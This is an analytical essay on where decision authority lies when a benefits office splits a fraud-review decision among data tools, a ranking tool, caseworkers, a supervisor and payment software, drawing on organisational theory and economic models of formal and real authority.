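# Locating decision authority when no single component of a human-AI system is autonomous

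## How one decision is divided between people and software

Decision authority is the power to settle a particular case, such as whether a bank grants a loan or an agency keeps paying a benefit. In a very small office, one person may hold all of it, from reading the application to writing the cheque. Larger organisations have long split this work among several people, and many now split it between people and software. For example, one program gathers the data, another scores the case, a person approves, and a third program carries out the result. When someone loses a loan or a benefit this way, it is hard to say where in the chain the decision was made.

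A hypothetical benefits office has 10,000 claims in payment each month. Before payday, a merging tool combines bank and payroll records so that every claim has recent information on the household's income. A scoring tool then scores each claim for fraud risk and sorts the claims from highest to lowest. The caseworkers have time to open 400 files, so they take the top 400. They suspend 340 claims and clear 60. A supervisor signs the 340 suspensions as one batch, and payment software stops the money. The other 9,600 claimants receive their payments as usual, and no person has looked at their files.

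The whole chain, from the first bank record to the missing payment, is a decision process. Each person, tool or procedure in it is a component, including the office's habit of starting at the top of the list and stopping at 400.

### Who suspended the claimant?

One of the 340 people whose money was stopped calls the office and asks who made that decision. The obvious answer is the caseworker, who read her file and chose to suspend her when clearing her was also possible. Sixty of the 400 files were cleared, so the choice was more than a formality.

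How much a person contributes to a decision depends on how long they spend reviewing the software's output. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades on two exercises, each with 41 student answers, which left under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were meant to improve interfaces and did not measure how many errors people missed, but they give some idea of what the job is like. A caseworker with a similar quota still makes a choice, but it is mostly about whether to disagree with the software's list.

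The supervisor has a different claim to authority, because no suspension takes effect until the supervisor signs, and in most offices the signature makes it official. The supervisor therefore has formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but may not have effective authority, which is actual control over which option is chosen. A supervisor who spends a full hour on the batch has between ten and eleven seconds for each claimant.

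The scoring tool cannot stop a payment, but it determines which files caseworkers review. If it had ranked the claimant 401st, no caseworker would have reviewed her file, and her money would have arrived on time whatever the file contained. Of the people the tool selected for review, 85% lost their payments, while nobody ranked lower did. This could be because the tool is good at finding bad claims and careful caseworkers agree with it, or because caseworkers defer to it. Only an audit of the files could show which.

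The last candidate is the office itself. It bought the tools, hired only enough staff for 400 reviews, and put its own name on the letter. Some research on workplace AI tends to support this view. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) builds on Herrmann and Pfeiffer's idea of "keeping the organization in the loop", which they drew from a case study of industrial maintenance. If a system there raises an alarm and the plant operator overrides it, the service team has to be able to understand why, so even a one-person override depends on what other people know and do. But the office may be too safe an answer. An office decides everything that its staff and tools do, so naming it doesn't help the claimant on the phone learn which step went against her. Sharing the role also carries a risk. When Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) worked through a hiring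 process on paper in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, they noticed that naming even two overseers created a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them.

### Four functions, and the trouble with a queue

Engineers' standard way of dividing such a process comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which was written to give designers an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far. The model has four functions: acquiring information by collecting and registering data, analysing the data to work out how things stand, selecting an action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a process can combine fully automatic data collection with an entirely human choice of action.

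The benefits office fits the scheme fairly well.

| Component | Function | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Merging tool | Acquires information | Judge a claim |
| Scoring tool | Analyses information and puts claims in order | Suspend anyone |
| Caseworker | Analyses further, then selects an action | Stop the money, or see claims below the top 400 |
| Supervisor | Confirms the selected action | Stop the money without the payment software |
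| Payment software | Carries out the action | Choose whose payment to stop |

An autonomous component is one that can select and carry out an action without any other component's contribution. The office has no such component. Even the payment software, which pays 9,600 claims that no person has looked at this month, only follows awards that the office made earlier. This definition is narrower than a common one. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early report on robotic weapons, defines autonomy as a machine's ability to operate without human supervision. The merging tool would meet that definition if it ran overnight in an empty building, even though it cannot suspend anybody.

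The scoring tool is a decision-support tool, meaning software that filters, scores, ranks or recommends but does not carry out the result. Writers on automation disagree about how close such tools come to deciding. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which uses the same four functions, describes systems that only analyse information and perhaps recommend an action, while a person makes the final selection. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) applies the functions to office work and classes tools that give recommendations as "decision automation". The same software can therefore be classed as either analysing or deciding. The definition used here leaves that disagreement open, because it distinguishes decision-support tools by the fact that they do not carry out the result.

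The four functions are hardest to apply when the task is to put cases in order. Parasuraman and his co-authors treated a priority list as a moderate form of automated information acquisition, since it arranges incoming information. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024), a review of experiments, reports a classification that counts a prioritised list of possible engagements as a low degree of decision automation. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a scheme for sorting tasks by how machines perform them, has one category for producing a score and another for producing a schedule or an allocation, and the benefits office's list belongs in both.

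The disagreement arises because the sorted list allocates caseworkers' attention as well as displaying information. If they had time for all 10,000 files, it would be little more than a display, but they have time for only 400. A score alone would not allocate attention in this way, because it describes one claim, whereas a rank also depends on everyone else's claims. A woman ranked 390th this month could fall to 450th next month with the same income and the same score because 60 riskier claims had arrived. The cut-off also moves with staffing. If illness among the caseworkers reduces the month's reviews to 350, the people ranked 351st to 400th keep their money without anyone having made a judgement about them.

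The choice of what to sort by matters just as much. Take one claim with a 30% risk of fraud that pays £200 a month, and another with a 10% risk that pays £900. Sorting by risk puts the smaller claim first. Sorting by expected loss puts the larger claim first, because 10% of £900 is £90, while 30% of £200 is only £60. The data and scores are identical, yet different people end up under review. Whoever picked the sorting rule, possibly a contractor years ago, contributed to each suspension, and the four-function scheme has no category for that contribution.

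The model also faces a broader criticism. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models of this family may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so their predictions may not match real-life observations. For example, a caseworker who sees that a claim ranked 12th out of 10,000 before reading the file may have partly selected the action before starting the analysis. The four functions are best read as a list of the work to be done, which leaves open how the people doing it think.

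### In the loop and on the loop

The common terms for a person's place in an automated process are older than these tools. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces them to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, in which M. J. Pedelty divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Later writers added a middle position, the human on the loop. In Human Rights Watch's definitions for weapons, a robot with a human in the loop can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A robot with a human on the loop does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it.

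Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define a person's role by what would happen without them rather than by their position relative to the loop. A person is in the loop, as a gate, if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop, as a switch, if decisions come out by default and the person can prevent or change them. Baum and Laux place the border between levels five and six of the ten-level automation scale by Parasuraman and his colleagues. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human vetoes in time. This is a difference in kind, even though it can be small in practice. On their account, a compulsory signature is a gate however routine it has become, so a person who approves everything without judgement is still in the loop but provides no oversight.

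Baum and Laux's definitions are the clearest available, but as they point out, whether someone is in the loop or on it depends on how the process is defined. If the process is suspending claims, the caseworker and the supervisor are both in the loop. If it is paying claims, the caseworker is on the loop, because the money goes out by default and the caseworker can only interrupt it, for no more than 4% of claims. If it is choosing which claims to review, no caseworker is in the loop or on it, because caseworkers just work through the list they receive. A manager who could adjust the scoring tool between months would count as on the loop in what Baum and Laux call the anticipatory sense, which means setting limits in advance. An official who tells the claimant that there was a human in the loop is right about the suspension, where both the caseworker and the supervisor were in the loop, but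 leaves out the step that determined whether anyone would open her file.

DiNapoli, a lawyer in the United States Army, finds the same ambiguity in a car with adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. He also objects that the phrase sets no minimum for how much the human must contribute and draws attention away from the people upstream who shaped the system. He allows that loops may still describe "solitary, isolated, and defined decision-making cycles", but that description does not fit the benefits office.

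The phrases first described machines, and applying them to other systems assumes that those systems also form a loop. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, go back to an early diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and co-authors. Sensors feed a controller, the controller drives actuators, and an extension of the circuit lets a remote operator monitor the machine and step in. Information travels one way and instructions travel back the other, forming a real loop with one machine and one overseer. Wilson and colleagues argue that decision systems lack the return path. In the benefits office, data come from banks and employers, a suspension goes out to a claimant, and nothing ordinarily flows back to where the data began. They also point out that "in the loop" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. A colleague who asks to stay in the loop wants information and does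 not usually expect to act on it. The supervisor with the batch of 340 may be in the loop mostly in that sense.

Some researchers want to keep the word "loop." *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) grants that current approaches deal with immediate interactions between individual humans and AI systems, and proposes extending the loop to design, deployment and governance. Gaube and colleagues also keep a feedback loop, but theirs covers the whole task, including the people, and they divide oversight among several roles: someone who can correct a single output, someone who follows patterns over weeks, and someone who enforces the rules. Their account can be right about a year of suspensions even if Wilson and colleagues are right about a single one. A director who reads the appeal results every month and has the scoring tool adjusted does close a loop for the office as a whole,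 but too late to help the claimant on the phone.

When no component of a decision process is autonomous, where in the process does decision authority lie? Should oversight duties apply to a single system or reviewer, or to the whole process?

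## What counts as a decision

Who suspended the claimant depends partly on what counts as a decision. People use the word for at least five things. When one official handles a claim alone, all five happen at the same desk within a few minutes, so nobody needs to tell them apart. Once several people and programs share the work, the five can happen at different times and places, and the answer given to the claimant on the phone depends on which one is meant.

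### Five accounts

In the everyday sense, people decide by making up their minds. On this view, the caseworker decided to suspend the claimant when, partway through her file, the caseworker stopped weighing the evidence and settled on suspension. This is why people care whether anybody read the file. But making up one's mind leaves little trace. In *Opening up Decision Making*, Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) imagine a company whose board minutes could give the wrong date for its decision to build a factory, because the owner may really have committed herself six months earlier, when she visited the site.

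The minutes do record a decision in another sense, official authorisation, in which someone with formal authority declares what will happen. In the benefits office, this is the supervisor's signature, which the office can produce on request. The signature exists whether or not the supervisor thought about the claimant.

A decision can also be located at its commitment point, the moment after which the result follows unless someone intervenes. Finding this point requires knowing how the process runs, but not what anyone thought or who formally signed. If the payment software stops the money for every claim in a signed batch, then under the office's rules the commitment point for a suspension is the supervisor's signature. But if the supervisor has signed every batch for three years without striking out a name, the commitment point in practice is the caseworker's earlier entry, because only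 an unusual act by the supervisor would change the result.

The other two accounts both draw on the American social scientist Herbert Simon. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), he used "decision" for any process that narrows the many things a person could do to the one they actually do. The process need not be deliberate, so a typist hitting a key makes a decision. If deciding is narrowing, one could look for the step that removes the most alternatives, although Simon did not propose this as a test. In the benefits office, the ranking and the limit of 400 reviews rule out suspension for 9,600 claims, and the caseworkers rule it out for only 60 more. By that count, most of the deciding happens before a caseworker opens a file.

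The count is different for the woman on the phone. She could still be paid or suspended after being placed in the top 400, and the caseworker removed one of those alternatives. The count also depends on which alternatives one includes. If the caseworker's screen offers only "suspend" and "clear", its designer has already removed several others, such as phoning her, asking for a payslip or reducing the payment by a quarter. If those are included, the designer removed more of her alternatives than anyone else did.

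Simon saw decision-making in an organisation as somewhat like a factory assembly line. The raw materials are "decision premises", his term for the facts and values that go into a choice. When a firm launches a new product, engineers supply some premises and specialists in marketing, finance and law supply others, so the decision is composite. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) quotes Simon as writing that hardly any decision in an organisation is one person's work, although final responsibility for an action may still rest with one definite person.

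The claimant's suspension has many such premises, including her payroll record, her score, the sorting rule, the caseworker's training and the office's view of how much suspicion is enough to stop payments. Some of these are values that nobody consciously adopted. In Simon's example, a recreation department that mostly runs athletics for teenage boys gives that aim a heavy weight in practice, whatever its administrator intended. Likewise, an office that sorts claims by fraud risk and ignores the sums at stake puts extra effort into small claims without anyone having argued for it.

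*Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* criticises Simon for assuming that the premises fit together sensibly. It describes organisations as often rational locally but rarely coherent as a whole. That could easily be true of the benefits office. The tool's developers may intend a high score to mean only "read this file first", while caseworkers treat it as evidence of fraud. Each group is reasonable, but the same payroll discrepancy then counts against the claimant twice, once when the tool ranks her and again when the caseworker reads her file.

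### Officials who could not find their own decisions

If decisions build up in this way, the people involved may not notice that they are making any. *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (Weiss, 1980) reports an example from a study of how officials used social science research. Carol Weiss and two colleagues interviewed 155 people in high-level positions in American federal, state and local mental health agencies. In trial interviews, the team asked officials what kinds of decisions they made. The question caused so much discomfort that the researchers replaced it with one about "the main functions of your job."

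Weiss kept one question about using research "in reaching decisions." Only 7% of officials described a specific use, 50% described general ones, and 10% said they used research but gave no example. Another 22% said they did not use it consciously, and 11% never used it. Weiss thought the answers were vague partly because research had blended with everything else the officials knew, and partly because many of them did not believe they made decisions at all.

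She gave three main reasons for this: many offices had a say in each matter, authority was split between levels of government, and many decisions took shape through small steps. Federal officials said that Congress made the real decisions and that the agencies providing care made the rest. State officials described themselves as a conduit for money. Local officials said rules from above left them little room. Even people at the top of an agency often felt they were rubber-stamping what the offices below had already negotiated.

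Weiss called the gradual process decision accretion. In one of her examples, staff at a local programme phone a federal agency to ask what to do when they have more applicants than places, and an agency employee improvises an answer. Within weeks, programmes in three more cities call and get the same advice, which has by then become policy. Other policies are side effects. A state agency short of space moves to a suburb with poor public transport, and so has fewer inner-city employees while its equal opportunity office is trying to recruit more minority staff.

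The benefits office's limit of 400 could have arisen in the same way. Perhaps the caseworkers managed to investigate 400 households in one busy month, and the next year's budget assumed the same figure without anyone asking whether it was the right number.

Weiss's interviews are better evidence of how officials see their work than of who had influence. She suspected that officials noticed other people's power more than their own, and she didn't count how many denied making decisions. The officials were also shaping policy over months or years. A caseworker with one file and two buttons could much more easily say when they made the choice. Accretion therefore describes how the office got its sorting rule and review limit better than it describes how the office suspended this claimant.

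### Three hard cases

The accounts disagree most about cases nobody has looked at. If the office reversed its default, the software would suspend everyone in the top 400 on payday unless a caseworker cleared them first. If half the staff then fell ill, a claimant could lose her money without anyone having opened her file. Her case can be compared with that of a man under the original rules whose fraudulent claim ranks 6,000th and is still paid, and with those of the 340 people whose suspensions the supervisor signs unread.

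| Account | Default suspension, file unopened | Claim ranked 6,000th | Batch signed unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making up one's mind | Nobody did so about her | Nobody did so this month | The caseworker did; the supervisor did only about the batch |
| Official authorisation | Approval of the default rule | The original award | The supervisor's signature |
| Commitment point | Loading the list into the payment software | The original award | The signature, or the caseworker's entry if the supervisor never refuses |
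| Most alternatives removed | The default rule, once nobody can read the file | The ranking and the limit of 400 | The caseworker's choice |
| Build-up of premises | Records, score, default rule, staff illness | Records, everyone's scores, staffing | Records, score, the caseworker's reading, the supervisor's trust |

The commitment point is most useful for the default suspension, because neither the person who chose the rule nor the person who approved it was thinking about this claimant. If the office loads the list on Monday and payday is Friday, the commitment point also shows how long a caseworker has to prevent a missed payment.

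It is much less useful for the claim ranked 6,000th, which the office has paid automatically since making the award, perhaps years before it bought the scoring tool. The date of the award therefore can't explain why the claim escaped review this month, which happened because it ranked so low. In a queue for something people want, such as a job interview, the same rank would amount to a rejection that nobody had issued. This is why political scientists treat agenda setting, or control over what reaches the person who chooses, as a form of power.

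The unread batch was validly authorised, but with very little thought. Under Simon's definition, people accept someone's authority when they follow that person's decision without examining its merits. He pointed out that superiors can accept a subordinate's authority in this way, as when an executive accepts a secretary's recommendation about file cabinets without re-examining it. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who signs caseworkers' decisions without reading them is accepting the caseworkers' authority, although the organisation chart places the supervisor above them. A signature can involve more than this. In an American contract dispute, Judge Sweeney upheld an official's decision because the official had learned the facts and adopted the conclusions as her own.

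### The argument that nobody decided

Another, more radical answer for the claimant is that no decision took place. Mintzberg and Waters (1990), in *Does Decision Get in the Way?*, argued that "decision" is a construct that observers read into events. Langley and colleagues, including Mintzberg, developed the idea. They quote a General Motors executive who often didn't know when the company had made a decision, because someone would sum up a developing position and everyone else would nod or state their terms. They also repeat a story about another carmaker whose top managers hired consultants to find out who had decided to introduce a major new model. Possibly nobody had. One person made a clay model, another saw what it meant for the engineering, and the car emerged after thousands of small steps.

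The story is hearsay, but their criticism of research methods doesn't depend on it. Researchers usually start from an action, such as the purchase of a computer, and assume that an identifiable commitment came before it. They then look for that commitment in bureaucracies, the organisations most likely to have documented one.

Applied to the benefits office, the argument would go like this:

1. A decision is a commitment to an action, which someone makes before the action happens.
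2. No component commits to stopping this claimant's money. The scoring tool ranks her, the caseworker proposes a suspension, the supervisor approves a batch and the payment software follows instructions.
3. A process commits to an action only if one of its components does.
4. The office therefore stopped her money without deciding to.

Langley and colleagues claim only that "decision" is sometimes an artificial construct, and that the commitment behind an action is more often vague than missing. Simon would reject premise 1, because he does not require selection to be conscious. But his definition is broad enough to include a typist's keystrokes, so it gives the claimant little help in finding the choice that matters. Premise 2 is doubtful when a caseworker has read the file. A caseworker who could have cleared the claimant, and who knows that the supervisor signs everything, has committed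 to the suspension even if the form calls it a proposal. The premise is much more plausible for the unopened file under the default rule.

Premise 3 is the weakest. When a committee votes three to two to close a library, no single member's vote closes it, yet the committee has plainly decided, because a rule makes the majority's vote the committee's decision. The office can have a similar rule, under which a signed batch counts as its decision on every claim in the batch.

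A further practical reply is that, to contest a suspension, the claimant needs a date from which the time limit for appeal runs, reasons she can dispute and an official who can reverse the result. Blame also needs an object, usually an act that someone could have done differently. *From Decision to Action in Organizations* (1995) makes the related argument that a theory of organisations needs the concept of decision because people inside organisations think and act in terms of decisions, and doing so helps them act and make sense of events. Chia (1994), in *The Concept of Decision*, criticises the concept but objects that replacing it with "action" or "change" leaves unsettled what kind of thing decision-making is.

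Claimants' need for a decision to appeal against is a good reason for an institution to designate one, though it does not prove that one occurred. Similarly, the law can date a house sale from the contract although the buyers chose the house weeks before. The claimant could then challenge the designated decision even if the no-decision argument is right about what went on in people's heads. The danger is that blame falls by default on whoever is at the designated point, which in this office is a supervisor with about ten seconds per claimant.

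### Choosing an account

Suppose the merging tool attached another woman's wages to the claimant's record because the two share a name. Explaining what happened requires following the premises. The wrong wages raised her score, the score moved her into the top 400, and the caseworker then saw income she had never declared. The signature explains none of this. The count of alternatives removed is more useful for explaining patterns across the whole month, such as why so many small claims end up under review.

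Official authorisation is the best account of a decision for someone contesting the suspension, because it gives her a date and a responsible official. It works only if she can also see what the decision was based on, since otherwise she cannot know that the wages were someone else's. If a default took effect and nobody authorised anything in her case, the office should have to send her a notice that counts as its decision. On appeal, it also matters whether anyone made up their mind about her, because that shows whether she got the human review the office says she had.

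To prevent another such error, the office needs to know the commitment point. Comparing dates of birth before the supervisor signs would catch the mistake while the payment is still scheduled. The same comparison a week later can only repair the damage, perhaps after the claimant has missed her rent. A check before signing would not help with claims ranked too low to be reviewed, so the office would also have to use some of its 400 reviews on files picked at random from the other 9,600.

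## Authority on paper and authority in effect

The supervisor in the benefits office has the right to stop a suspension but little time to use it, while the contractor who picked the sorting rule shaped the list without any such right. To compare their positions, it helps to separate authority from the expertise, influence and power that often go with it.

Authority is the right to decide. It comes from law, rank or a contract, and people keep it whether or not they use it. Expertise means knowing more about a matter than others do, and it gives no right to decide. Influence and power both change what someone else does. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) say that one person has power over another when the two disagree and the other gives way for fear of a penalty, whereas influence involves no threat. In their example, an armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt.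 If the man stops because he fears the gun, the sentry has power over him. If he is a soldier who stops because he believes in obeying sentries, he would have stopped even if the sentry were unarmed.

Bachrach and Baratz call the soldier's case authority, and they say a person has authority only when other people accept that person's orders as reasonable. By that standard, a captain has no authority once the crew has mutinied. In the legal sense of the word, the captain still has the right to command. The legal sense suits a benefits office better, because a supervisor keeps the right to sign even after losing the caseworkers' respect.

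A thermometer reading of 39.5°C can influence what a doctor prescribes, but it has no authority. No rule requires the doctor to treat the number, and a doctor who sends the patient home anyway does not have to file an explanation. A fraud score could work in the same way. But if the office adopted a rule that any score above 90 means suspension, whoever made the rule would hold the right to decide, and the score would determine the outcome of each case.

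The score would also have a different role if caseworkers kept the right to decide but had to justify every departure from it. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers who use AI, classes a recommendation system as a "manager" when the institution expects people to follow it and to justify departures, and as an "assistant" when evaluating and overriding it is a normal part of the job. The healthcare workers in the study mostly had assistants, but one person in management described a weekly visitor who checked that staff were following the system properly. On this account, the same software could be an assistant in one office and a manager in another.

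### How an adviser comes to settle most cases

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) model how someone with no right to decide can still control most of the outcomes. They call effective authority "real authority". In their model, a boss holds formal authority and a subordinate gives advice. The two face at least three possible projects that look identical at the start. Some are so bad that, without information, both people would rather do nothing than pick one.

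Each then tries to learn what the projects are worth. The boss learns everything with probability *E* and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate does the same with probability *e*, then recommends a project. If the boss knows what the projects are worth, he or she picks the one he or she prefers, whatever the advice. Otherwise, the boss approves the recommendation, because it is better on average than doing nothing. The table shows the results when *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.9.

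| Who knows the facts | Result | Formula | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boss, with or without the adviser | The boss's choice | *E* | 10% |
| Only the adviser | The adviser's choice | (1−*E*)*e* | 81% |
| Neither | Nothing happens | (1−*E*)(1−*e*) | 9% |

The boss could overrule the adviser in every case, but the adviser settles 81% of them and the boss 10%.

Open disagreement would be rarer still. Suppose the boss and the adviser favour the same project 60% of the time. The boss overrules the adviser only when both know the facts and they disagree, which happens in 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 3.6%, of cases. An auditor who counted reversals would therefore underestimate the boss's control. Aghion and Tirole add that advisers stop proposing what they expect the boss to refuse, so the count would miss those cases as well.

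The model depends on how far the two people's interests agree, which Aghion and Tirole measure as α, a number between 0 and 1. If the boss's favourite project is worth 100 to the boss, the adviser's favourite is worth 100α on average. With α at 0.6, the boss can expect 10 from the cases the boss settles and 48.6 from those the adviser settles, before counting the cost of effort. If α falls to 0.2, the adviser's cases bring only 16.2, but the boss still approves them because a project worth 20 is better than nothing. Poor agreement alone therefore doesn't take control away from the adviser, but it gives the boss more reason to learn the facts. The gain from knowing them for certain is 100(1−α*e*), where *e* is the adviser's probability of learning them, and it rises from 46 to 82.

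Whether the boss can act on that reason depends on the boss's workload. In the model, a boss with more subordinates learns less about each one's projects, and a boss with an urgent decision investigates briefly or not at all. Aghion and Tirole argue that the best-run firm always overloads its bosses somewhat, because subordinates work harder to find good projects when they expect little interference, and an overloaded boss has too little time to interfere much.

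Even a boss who knows nothing about the projects may have some leverage. If one of them would seriously harm the boss, the boss can refuse to sign until the adviser supplies evidence that the recommended project isn't the harmful one. The supervisor in the benefits office could likewise send back any batch that lacked a comparison of dates of birth, without opening the files.

### Where software departs from the model

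In the model, an adviser who has learned nothing admits it, and nothing happens. But a scoring tool usually scores every claim, even one with another woman's wages attached. If the supervisor can't tell well-founded scores from unfounded ones and approves them all, the software settles the cases in the last row of the table as well as those in the row above. It then settles 90% of cases, and in a tenth of those nobody has the facts.

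Aghion and Tirole argue that overloading a boss can help an organization because subordinates work harder when left alone. That argument fails for a scoring tool, since software doesn't respond that way. If a supervisor has too many files from the tool to check, the office loses control and gets no extra effort from the tool, though it might get some from the caseworkers.

A tool has no interests of its own, so the question is whose aims shaped it. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a boss can bring subordinates' interests closer through recruitment and training. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that organisations renting a commercial language model cannot do this, because the vendor has already trained it towards certain values and customers can adjust only their instructions. To test this, Park gave models 20 two-option business scenarios and tried to reverse their recommendations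 by changing the circumstances. One model, Meta's Llama, was tested both before and after the training that instils the vendor's values, and was much less able to change its recommendation afterwards, even when the context gave a legitimate reason to. In Simon's terms, the vendor supplies some of the premises and the customer can't remove them. This rigidity can be useful, since it also makes it harder for a manager to talk the model out of honesty. The constraint matters less for an office that built its own scoring tool and can change the sorting rule.

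People may also be less willing to defer than the model assumes. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) found that participants delegated too little to both human and AI agents, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did. They were somewhat more willing to delegate to the AI. The paper suggests that people may simply like to make their own decisions. If so, the 81% is too high for people who have time to choose, but may be about right for someone with 340 names to approve before payday.

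### Why a better tool can reduce human effort

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, put an AI into the Aghion-Tirole model and asked whether it or a human worker should have the final say. The AI takes over the boss's job of finding the organisation's best option, which it does with probability *E* and without effort. The worker still chooses how hard to look, and has private preferences, such as a lorry driver's wish to go through a friend's town for lunch.

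If the AI has the final say, the worker's effort affects the result only when the AI finds nothing. Effort matters more often when the worker has the final say, though the difference is smaller if the worker would be happy with the AI's choice anyway. People therefore work harder when they have the final say. Under either arrangement, they work less as the AI improves, which Athey and colleagues compare to falling asleep at the wheel.

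The loss of effort can outweigh the improvement in the tool. In the simplest version of the model, when the AI has the final say, the worker's chance of finding a good option is 1−*E*. If the best option is worth 1 to the organisation, its expected payoff is *E* + α(1−*E*)². Here α measures how closely the worker's interests match the organisation's, and the table sets it at 0.9, a close match.

| AI's chance of finding the best option | Worker's chance of finding a good one | Organisation's payoff |
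|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 100% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.78 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.72 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.74 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.84 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.91 |

With these numbers, an AI that succeeds 80% of the time leaves the organisation worse off than having no AI, and the break-even point is about 89%. This result holds only when workers do very well on their own and slacken quickly. If α is 0.5, any AI is an improvement, because the organisation gets less from its workers without AI.

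Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation might sensibly leave the final say with a person even when the AI predicts better, or install a less reliable AI than it could. It might even install an "antagonistic" AI, whose picks workers dislike so much that they work harder to avoid them. In the model, however, a near-perfect AI should have the final say.

This model is theoretical, with no data behind it, and it counts only the organisation's payoff. A claimant who wrongly loses her rent money matters in it only if her loss also harms the office. The model also concerns the effort of finding good options, whereas a caseworker's effort goes mostly into checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) extends the idea to checking. In that paper, whether people stay engaged or become a formality depends on the work they put into verifying AI output.

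Leaving the final say with a person may change less than it seems to. *AI as Strategist*, which also uses a formal model, finds that an AI needs less formal authority in the areas where its analysis is better, presumably because people follow good advice without being ordered to.

### Control over what reaches the chooser

In both models, the person with the final say can consider every case. Agenda setting comes earlier and determines which cases or options that person sees. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies it in local budget referendums, where a board proposes a level of spending and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending goes to a fallback level set by law.

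A deciding voter might want to spend 100 and dislike every pound above that as much as every pound below. The voter will then accept a budget as high as 120 if rejecting it means spending 80, and as high as 200 if rejecting it means spending nothing. The worse the outcome of rejection is for the voter, the larger the budget the board can get. When rejection means spending nothing, a board that wants the largest possible budget can propose 200 and win, although the voter wanted half that and was free to refuse.

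Romer and Rosenthal's 1978 paper proposes a test of their model but does not carry it out. The test would use Oregon, where each school district's fallback grew by 6% a year from a base tied to its spending in 1916. In many districts the fallback was zero. The model predicts that, other things being equal, these districts would spend more than districts with a generous base.

The same mechanism could operate on a caseworker's screen. Suppose the buttons are "suspend" and "clear", and clearing a claim closes the file for a year. A caseworker who is mildly suspicious of a claim may well suspend it. If clearing the claim only puts it back in next month's pool, the same caseworker may clear it on the same evidence. The screen's designer has then changed the result, even though the caseworker still has the right to decide.

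An issue can also stay off the agenda. Bachrach and Baratz used the term "nondecision-making" for limiting decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that this idea mixes covert control by particular people with biases that nobody arranged, and gives researchers little help in studying either. A ranked queue avoids some of this difficulty because the list shows who ranked 401st and the sorting rule explains why, even if the designer didn't intend to protect anyone.

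The effect of a queue on unread cases is clearest when those cases are rejected by default. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, 100 of them are suitable, and a manager has time to read 50 applications. A tool ranks all 1,000 and puts 30 of the suitable people in the top 50. Even if the manager judges those 50 perfectly, the other 70 suitable people are rejected. A manager with better judgment would not help them, because their rejection follows entirely from their rank, the limit of 50 and the rule that unread applications fail.

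The queue in the benefits office settles unread claims in the same way, though in the claimants' favour. If the caseworkers understand half of the 400 files they open, they know the facts about 200 of the 10,000 claims, so *E* is 2% for the month. Letting them open files from anywhere on the list would reduce the queue's influence, provided they had some reason to look beyond the top.

### The right to refuse

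A serious objection is that someone with an unlimited right to refuse always holds the authority, and other people's control lasts only as long as that person allows it. On this view, signing 340 suspensions unread is the supervisor's choice.

A veto can matter even if no one uses it. Aghion and Tirole describe bosses who build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because the boss could judge the small matters too but deliberately leaves them alone. Bachrach and Baratz describe a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass. His perfect record doesn't show that he has power over Congress, and may show that Congress has power over him. Likewise, caseworkers who know that their supervisor rejects weak evidence will stop sending weak cases, so a supervisor who approves everything might have complete control or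 none.

The objection is correct that the supervisor has formal authority in either case, but that doesn't mean the supervisor controls which claimants lose their money. A veto at the end of the process doesn't affect claims that never get that far. For the claims that do, it gives the supervisor control only if they can use it to separate good suspensions from bad ones, which requires information, time, a workable alternative and freedom from penalty.

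*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a similar test for research teams. Approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for more checks, and actually override or escalate the decision. It warns that providing explanations or confidence scores has not reliably improved how well people and AI perform together. In the case of the mistaken wages, an explanation of the claimant's score would have pointed to the undeclared income, which was itself the error. The supervisor needed information from outside the tool, such as a date of birth or a phone call. People also need to remember how to judge a case unaided. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, advise organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires maintaining the expertise for it.

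At five minutes a file, reviewing 340 files takes more than 28 hours. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls case-by-case approval the strongest form of human control, but says it turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows. A supervisor with only one hour can veto the whole batch but has very little power to veto any one claim in it.

Refusal also has to have an acceptable result. If the supervisor can only approve or reject the whole batch, and rejecting it would keep paying dozens of obvious frauds, the supervisor is in the position of the voter whose fallback is zero. It would help if the supervisor could strike out one name, or postpone a suspension for a week while someone phones the claimant.

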